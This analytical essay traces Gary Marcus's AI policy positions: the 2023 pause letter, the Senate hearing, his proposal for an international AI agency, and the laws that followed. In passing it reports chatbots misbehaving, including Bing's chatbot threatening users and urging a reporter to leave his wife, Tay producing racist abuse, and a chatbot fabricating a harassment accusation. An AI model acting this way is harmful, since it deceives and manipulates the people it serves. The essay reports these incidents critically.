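Marcus had first called for a pause a month before the letter, in an essay with Michelle Rempel Garner, a Canadian member of Parliament. *Is it time to hit the pause button on AI?* gives no date, but it says Microsoft had released its new Bing search engine "earlier this month", so it dates from February 2023. Bing's chatbot had threatened users and urged a New York Times reporter to leave his wife. Disturbing incidents had occurred months before the public launch, and Microsoft probably knew about them when it went ahead.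 The company was now in a race with Google, and Marcus and Rempel Garner contrasted its decision with the one it made in 2016, when it pulled an earlier chatbot, Tay, that had begun producing racist abuse.

Marcus and Rempel Garner considered three policies. Governments could leave the companies alone, or they could ban this kind of AI outright, as the psychologist Geoffrey Miller had proposed. The two preferred a third option, which was to let research continue under rules but pause large-scale deployment, such as releasing an open-ended chatbot to hundreds of millions of people, until there was a framework for making it safe. They modeled this on medicine, where a company tests a drug on a few people before selling it to everyone.

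This policy closely fits Marcus's worries, because if the danger comes from the number of users and the system's access to the world, the time to step in is before release.

The open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asked all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, starting immediately. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and for governments to impose it if the labs did not agree quickly. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, dated the letter March 22, 2023. It was public by March 29, when Kahn (2023) reported in Fortune that more than 1,100 people had signed, among them Elon Musk and the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak.

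During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, checked by outside auditors, to make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories said they did not want to stop AI development in general. They also asked for other measures, including new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks to identify synthetic media, and liability for harm. By May 5 the letter had 27,565 signatures.

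Marcus announced that he had signed the letter but had "no hand in drafting it". He asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, and how anyone would know, given that OpenAI had published no details of GPT-4's design or training data. This is a serious practical problem because a lab can count the computing power it plans to use, but it finds out what a model can do only after training it, when it may already have broken the pause. Marcus supported the letter's spirit, which he took to be that people should proceed with caution until they better understood the risks and benefits.

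The larger problem is that the letter's main request would not have affected the systems that worried him most, because ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the new Bing were already out. A company could have fully complied with the pause and spent the six months connecting GPT-4 to people's email and bank accounts. The letter's other measures fit his concerns better, particularly the watermarks, which resemble his December proposals for verifying where content comes from.

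In early May, Marcus admitted that he didn't really expect a training pause to make a difference and that he had signed the letter mostly to stand with other critics of AI. He would have preferred a pause on releasing new models. In the Senate that month, he also argued for a moratorium on deployment rather than development, according to Commonweal, while Sam Altman resisted one on development.

So Marcus did not have to believe AGI was near to sign the letter, but his signature is better evidence of whose side he was on than of the policy he wanted.

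### The critics and his replies

Marcus's tweet promoting the letter got more than five million views and, he wrote, immense pushback. He answered the criticism in *The Open Letter Controversy*.

Some critics objected to the letter's sponsors. The Musk Foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about $4.2 million, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Musk had also cofounded OpenAI and left on poor terms, which gave him a possible motive for wanting it to slow down. Marcus replied that people should judge the letter by its content, and that most signatories had nothing to do with the institute. He is right that Musk's motives have no bearing on whether a pause was a good idea. But he also said the real news was who had signed, since he and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio had debated each other heatedly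 in 2019 and now agreed. If Bengio's name counts in the letter's favor, it is hard to see why Musk's should not count at all. Forged signatures on the early list, including one in Xi Jinping's name, didn't help either.

The objection that a pause would help China was harder to answer. In a comment on Scott Aaronson's post *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, the computer scientist Henry Kautz thought it was wishful thinking to expect a government moratorium to last only six months or cover only language models. He expected it to cripple AI research in the US and Europe for years "while China kept charging ahead". Marcus mentioned China among the subjects of the pushback but did not answer the objection. The letter's condition that a pause include all key actors is a partial answer, since a pause without Chinese labs would arguably not meet it. But the signatories did not say how anyone would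 bring China in or check that it was complying.

The criticism that hurt most came from people who shared many of Marcus's worries. The letter's first reference is to *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. On March 31 the four wrote that they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, but that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these, Fox Business reported in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They objected to phrases like "powerful digital minds". In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that the letter promoted a view of AI that benefits the institute's supporters, and that ignoring present harms "is a privilege that some of us don't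 have". She also found "more powerful than GPT-4" unclear.

Marcus conceded that concerns about the letter's "hypey-ness" were legitimate but said they did not weaken the case for reining in systems that companies were releasing on an unprecedented scale. He added that many signatories cared at least as much about short-term risks. These arguments support regulation but not this particular pause. The signatories had asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds" that might outsmart and replace them, and that fear is a reason to stop the next training run. But Marcus thought the next model would have much the same flaws as the last, so he had less reason to stop it and more reason to control how companies used the models they already had.

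He also complained that most critics had proposed no alternative. The four authors did propose one in the *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, Gebru's research institute. They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices.

### Aaronson's four questions

Aaronson, a computer scientist who had tested DALL-E 2 with Marcus and Davis, was spending the year at OpenAI working on safety. He did not find extreme caution absurd, and said that one major tragedy caused by a generative model might be enough for him to support a pause. But first he asked the signatories whether their reasoning would also have stopped the printing press, why the pause should last six months, how anyone would know when it was safe to resume, and how people who had ridiculed GPT until the week before could now call it dangerous.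 If GPT-4 was dangerous because it was too stupid, he argued, then GPT-5 should be smarter and safer, and OpenAI should build it as fast as possible.

The last question applies to Davis too, since he had also signed. Marcus can mostly answer it with his distinction between power and intelligence. Aaronson's inference fails for deliberate misuse, because a smarter model is more useful to a fraudster. For accidents, the total harm depends on how often people use a system as well as how often it goes wrong. If GPT-5 made a tenth as many errors per task but people gave it a hundred times as many tasks, it would make ten times as many errors. Marcus later made part of this argument in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, where he wrote that a stupid AI can still produce propaganda and that one prone to hallucination could end up choosing targets for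 weapons.

His answer to the question about the printing press is weaker. He compared AI with medicine, aviation and cars, which governments regulate, but regulating cars is different from pausing work on better engines. The signatories' own precedents, such as human cloning, are closer to the pause they requested, though halting cloning affected far fewer users.

A friend who had signed the letter explained the six months to Aaronson. Researchers had written papers on the safety of ChatGPT, which became obsolete when GPT-4 came out. Aaronson joked that six months was just long enough to get papers into AI conferences. The friend's complaint is reasonable, since outsiders cannot test a system properly if its maker replaces it every few months. But this again supports slower releases more than slower training.

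Marcus, above all, needed to say when training should resume. He thought language models were inherently unreliable, so no amount of auditing would have made a bigger one "safe beyond a reasonable doubt" by September 2023. On his view, the pause should have lasted until somebody invented a different kind of AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who wanted to shut down scaling entirely, said openly that six months was far too short. Aaronson disagreed with Yudkowsky but thought his position was consistent.

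### After the letter

Silicon Valley "did not heed" the call to pause, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025), which covered a petition from the same institute that October. In December 2025, Marcus told an audience that "you can't really align" language models and called them a "dress rehearsal" for AGI, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025). He had also used the phrase "dress rehearsal" in March 2023.

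In 2026 he became more insistent. Marcus (2026) wrote on June 10 that slowing down was "a choice" and that tremendous harm would eventually result if the leading labs kept refusing to do it. He added that essentially all of his warnings of this kind had come true. His warning about the 2024 election is an exception.

He went further in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (September 9, 2026). Jacob Coxon, an engineer who had just left Anthropic, had written that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, had publicly agreed that the danger was real. Marcus still doubted that humanity would die out, because people are too widespread and resilient. "My p(doom) is low; my p(dystopia) is high," he wrote, using insiders' shorthand for the probability of catastrophe. He feared pathogens designed with AI, wars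 started or escalated by disinformation, and attacks on vital infrastructure. He called for a pause on building "(or at least deploying)" incorrigible AI, his term for AI that people cannot trust or align with human values. He also called for a public boycott until the labs fixed their problems.

This time he said the pause should last until developers can ensure that the systems are reliable. He thought they might have to go back to "deterministic" AI, which always gives the same output for the same input, and noted that no search engine had ever unexpectedly hacked a website. But a deterministic program can be wrong every time, and search engines are harmless largely because nobody lets them act on what they find. The search engine example therefore supports his older argument about access better than his new one about determinism. A boycott also fits the older argument, since it would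 reduce the number of people using the systems.

He also finally answered the objection about China. "It is time to make a deal with China," he wrote, and called this obvious. He quoted the journalist Derek Thompson, who had asked whether anyone was really sure that China's Communist Party wanted to build a system it could not control. Thompson's question weakens the assumption that China would carry on regardless, but it leaves open how either country would check that the other had stopped.

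Within days Altman, Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, all said that AI development needed to slow down. A coordinated slowdown still faced several obstacles as of October 5, according to *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026).

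## What did he ask of governments, and what came of it?

Marcus wanted companies to hold back large releases until somebody had checked that the systems were safe. He partly answered who would do the checking in The Economist on April 18, 2023, four weeks after the date on the pause letter. Marcus and Reuel (2023), in *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence*, called for a global, neutral, nonprofit International Agency for AI. Anka Reuel was then a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford.

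They used examples to explain what the agency would do. An employer could give ChatGPT a job candidate's entire file and ask it to assess the candidate, and nobody could ensure that the answer was unbiased. The agency would work out how to handle such uses and build tools to audit them. It would also find ways to measure how much misinformation there is, how fast it is growing and how much AI adds to it. It would keep experts on call for surprises like AutoGPT, a new program that let amateurs use unreliable AI systems to control other unreliable ones.

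Measuring misinformation is the best of these ideas. Marcus was predicting a flood of it, and without measurements it is hard to say how much came.

The essay was vaguer about who would take part and who would pay. Governments, large technology companies, nonprofits, academics and the public would all be involved, with support from "governments, big business and society". Marcus and Reuel did not explain how an agency that took money from technology companies would stay neutral about their products. According to TwinMind's *The Urgent Risks of Runaway AI*, an automated summary, Marcus made the same proposal in a TED talk that month and was open to a role for the United Nations or to philanthropic funding. In *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together*, written in early May just after Geoffrey Hinton left Google, he asked philanthropists for help and said he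 had spent all his time since TED gathering collaborators.

They cited a poll in which 91 percent of 13,000 people in 11 countries agreed that AI needs careful management, but a person could agree with that and still not want a new agency.

### CERN, the IAEA, the IPCC and the FDA

Marcus and Reuel also left open whether the agency could compel compliance. They mentioned the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has inspection rights, and the International Civil Aviation Organization, whose members take its advice but make their own laws. Over the next month, Marcus and others suggested more models for the agency, with quite different functions.

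| Model | What it does now | What an AI version would do | Who raised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Runs shared research in particle physics | Research how to make AI safe | Marcus |
| IAEA | Inspects nuclear sites | Check that developers keep to agreed limits | Marcus and Reuel; Sam Altman |
| IPCC | Assesses climate science for governments | Give governments an agreed account of the risks | Senator Chris Coons |
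| FDA | Decides whether a drug may go on sale in the US | Review AI systems before mass release | Marcus |

Marcus's reference to CERN caused the most confusion. Senator Dick Durbin took CERN for "the international arbiter of nuclear research", but it is a laboratory and does not arbitrate research. Other people use "CERN for AI" to mean something much bigger than Marcus did. Brundage's *My recent lecture at Berkeley* describes a project in which many countries and companies would pool their resources to develop AI. Such a laboratory would itself need a regulator.

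The IAEA comparison works only if AI inspectors have something to track, as nuclear inspectors track uranium and plutonium. Altman thought governments might be able to use the supply of advanced chips to control AI in a similar way. Counting chips would help them find out who is training a very large model, but not whether the model gives bad medical advice, which was the kind of failure Marcus kept bringing up.

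Marcus's strongest demand did not require a treaty, because only the FDA can keep a product off the market, and it is a national agency.

### The hearing of May 16, 2023

A Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard three witnesses that day: Marcus, Altman and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. Its chair, Richard Blumenthal, began by playing a recording in which a software clone of his voice, made from his speeches, read remarks that ChatGPT had written.

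According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Marcus said the country faced a "perfect storm": companies were behaving irresponsibly and releasing AI widely, regulation was inadequate, and the systems were inherently unreliable. He said a chatbot had accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a Washington Post article that didn't exist. A lawyer had told him that defendants were starting to dismiss genuine evidence as made up. His written statement also contained an invented story about extraterrestrials, which is missing from the printed transcript of his spoken testimony.

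He told the senators that Microsoft had changed the course of his work. When the company kept its Bing chatbot on the market that February despite the chatbot's obvious problems, he stopped writing much about technical questions and turned to policy.

In the best-known exchange, Blumenthal quoted Altman's old remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. He suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind and asked him about his biggest nightmare, and Altman talked about jobs. When Marcus's turn came, he pointed out that Altman had never named his worst fear and said it was "germane to find out". Altman then said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". This was more candid than his answer to Blumenthal, though he still did not mention extinction.

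Marcus also expected AGI to replace a large fraction of human jobs eventually, and put the timing at "maybe let's say it's 50 years". He picked that number for the sake of argument, having just said that nobody knew whether the effect on jobs would take 10 years or 100. He was more definite that in 20 years people would laugh at the AI of 2023 because it was unreliable, couldn't really plan and had limited reasoning. For reasoning, at least, 20 years was far too long, since AI systems were proving famous conjectures a little over three years after he spoke.

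### Three witnesses and a new agency

Durbin asked which existing agency could handle all this. Marcus said that several could help but that the US probably needed a new Cabinet-level organization, because the risks were numerous, the technology was moving fast and somebody had to coordinate the response. Senator John Kennedy then asked each witness for two or three specific rules. Marcus proposed:

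1. a safety review like the FDA's before a company releases a system to something like 100 million people;
2. a nimble agency that would monitor systems before and after release and could recall them;
3. funding for research on trustworthy AI, including systems that can reason about what they are doing.

The third would have paid for the kind of research Marcus had long recommended. He may also have had a business interest, since *AI's 'Fog of War'* (2023), an interview in The Atlantic, noted that he had explored starting another AI company. That is a reason to check who would get the money, but public funding for safety research is easy to defend on other grounds.

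Altman's proposals sounded similar to Marcus's. He wanted an agency to license AI above a certain level of capability, safety tests that a model must pass before release, and independent audits. But he told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was meant for more powerful future systems, not for what models could do in 2023. He suggested that the threshold could be the ability to change people's beliefs or to help create new biological agents. Marcus wanted a review of the chatbots people were already using, with the threshold set by the number of users.

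A threshold based on the number of users would miss a single terrorist who could do great harm with a capable model. Altman's threshold was based on capability, so it would miss a mediocre chatbot that could give bad medical advice to millions. Because their thresholds differed, Marcus and Altman agreed less than they seemed to when Senator Lindsey Graham got both to support an agency.

Montgomery disagreed more openly. She wanted "precision regulation", with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses of AI, and told Graham that she didn't think the US needed an agency for the technology itself. She argued that existing regulators could act sooner. Hirono objected that regulating by use would be difficult because the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud. Montgomery's case was reasonable for hiring and lending, where a company chooses the use and the law already forbids discrimination,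 but weaker for chatbots that people can use for anything. She later agreed with Senator Cory Booker that she could imagine a need for a specialized agency.

### "Over my pay grade"

On June 13, Marcus (2023) added some details in *Replies to Senate Queries*. He again asked for a national agency and a global one. A company planning a large release would have to submit a safety case, and outside experts could demand more data or further safeguards. Small research releases would need little more than registration. He also wanted audits after release, more openness about training data, and licenses and watermarks that would let people trace harm to a company.

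Alondra Nelson, who had worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, liked the FDA comparison because the FDA makes companies show that their products are safe. "Amen," Marcus replied in Aventine's *The Race to Control AI*, an episode of his podcast. But Nelson called the FDA an imperfect example, and it is, because a drug has a stated purpose and stays the same after approval, while people use a chatbot for thousands of purposes and its maker can change it every week. A regulator would have to decide which changes need a new review, a question Marcus did not discuss.

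The pause letter had asked for systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", but Marcus told Hirono that a company should show why the benefits outweigh the harms, a standard that a language model could at least meet. He was stricter about copyright, and wanted companies to use protected work only with permission. After perhaps three years, he wanted to cut off any system that could not identify its sources and pay their creators, though he admitted that systems could not yet do this.

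The senators pressed hardest on enforcement. Blumenthal, a former prosecutor, warned that Congress could create ten agencies and the companies would still "run circles around them" unless the agencies had enough money and scientists. Marcus's outside experts would help with this, provided they didn't depend on the companies for their next job. But licenses and watermarks do little about models that anybody can download and run at home. Marcus had brought up one such model, from Meta, at TED, as TwinMind recorded.

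Durbin asked how an international body could get the authority to regulate everyone involved in AI fairly. Marcus said this was "probably over my pay grade", and when Coons asked which organization should lead the talks, he said he was still feeling his way. He did argue that companies had a reason to cooperate, since they would not want to train 190 expensive models for 190 sets of national rules. This argument is weak, because a company can often meet local rules by filtering or adjusting its existing model.

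Graham said that no world organization would get this right without dealing with China. Marcus had a partial answer to that concern for an American regulator, but no comparable one for a global agency. He distinguished research, which the US needed to keep pace with its rivals, from release on a massive scale. A company could release a product to a million people, or ten million, and find the problems before it reached a hundred million. That would set the US back less than a pause on training, though a delayed product also earns no money for research.

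Marcus and Reuel wanted their global agency to consider how governments might penalize people for spreading misinformation widely. Coons had pointed out that China wanted its AI to reinforce the Communist Party's values, and it is hard to see how China and the US would agree on what counts as misinformation. The Reason Foundation's *An international AI regulatory agency would threaten free speech, politicize AI* warned that a powerful government could punish anyone who used AI for unapproved purposes, which goes well beyond anything in Marcus and Reuel's essay. Nabil, in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, made the broader objection that one agency could not handle such varied problems for such divided members.

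Marcus raised the danger of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulator. He told Senator Peter Welch that rules could become a kind of greenwashing, with so much paperwork that only big companies could cope. The lighter rules he proposed for small releases would reduce that risk. Senator Josh Hawley thought that agencies usually ended up captured and wanted to let people sue AI companies instead. Marcus was willing to keep lawsuits as one tool but said that litigation could take a decade or more. When Hawley asked whether he thought it would be slower than Congress, Marcus said that in some ways he did.

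### From the hearing to the OpenAI crisis

In June, Marcus wrote in *Two models of AI oversight* that the hearing was "in many ways the highlight of my career". He had expected much less agreement between the parties. Altman had told him before the hearing that he supported an international agency, according to *Controlling AI* (Marcus, 2023), a reprint. But some of what governments had done since the hearing worried Marcus. In slides on the website of the International Monetary Fund's evaluation office, he called regulatory capture the nightmare.

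Marcus also tried to start without governments. *Jumpstarting AI Governance* announced the Center for the Advancement of Trustworthy AI, which would offer countries tools for auditing systems and examining them before release. He hoped countries would quickly adopt a good set of tools. Doing so could save a country a lot of work, but the country would still need a law to make companies submit to the tests.

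That autumn Marcus returned to the idea of a shared laboratory, which he said he had first proposed in 2017. In *A CERN for AI and the Global Governance*, he still favored one for AI safety, as long as it covered a balanced range of risks.

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI, which Marcus discussed in one of his next posts. It required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training runs and share the results of safety tests. This gave Marcus some of the transparency he had asked for, but the order did not require developers to get approval before releasing a model. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

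Less than three weeks after Biden signed the executive order on AI, OpenAI's board fired Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. Marcus posted about the episode repeatedly (Marcus, 2023, *Sitemap*). He took the title of one post, "No one person should be trusted here", from a remark Altman had made about himself. In the title of another, he wrote that unelected tech leaders should not decide critical national security questions on their own.

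The crisis supports what Marcus had told the senators. Altman had assured them that a nonprofit governed OpenAI. Marcus had replied that "missions drift" and that the company was largely beholden to Microsoft. In November the nonprofit's board used its main power and fired Altman, and within a week most of the board's members were gone. Whether or not the firing was right, a government could hardly rely on such a board to stop a dangerous release.

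### What governments built

No government has created the agency that Marcus and Reuel described. After the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, Chatham House reported that Britain, the US, Japan and Canada had national safety institutes, which were starting to sign agreements with one another, but that no single global institution coordinated the work. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) had predicted something close to this in March of that year, with many overlapping institutions and no tidy solution.

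In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess AI's risks and opportunities. Its role is roughly that of the IPCC, which Coons had suggested as a model. The panel can report the evidence to governments, but it cannot inspect a laboratory or stop a release.

Altman had changed his message by May 2025, when he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". Two years earlier, the first item on his list for Kennedy had been an agency that could grant and revoke licenses. He had also warned in 2023 that regulation could slow American companies and let China move ahead, but by 2025 that concern had replaced his licensing proposal.

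American states have gone furthest on transparency. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will also require yearly independent audits from 2028, the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Marcus had asked for audits and openness in his written answers, but none of these laws requires the review before release that he put first.

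As of December 4, 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to Marcus's first request, because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. However, the regulator would be part of the Commerce Department, and the bill would cover models based on how advanced they are, as Altman proposed in 2023, rather than on whether they have 100 million users.

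Another of the three, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable when their models unintentionally harm third parties, which is close to what Hawley wanted. Marcus told Hawley that the courts would be slower than Congress in some ways, but three and a half years later, none of the proposals has become law.
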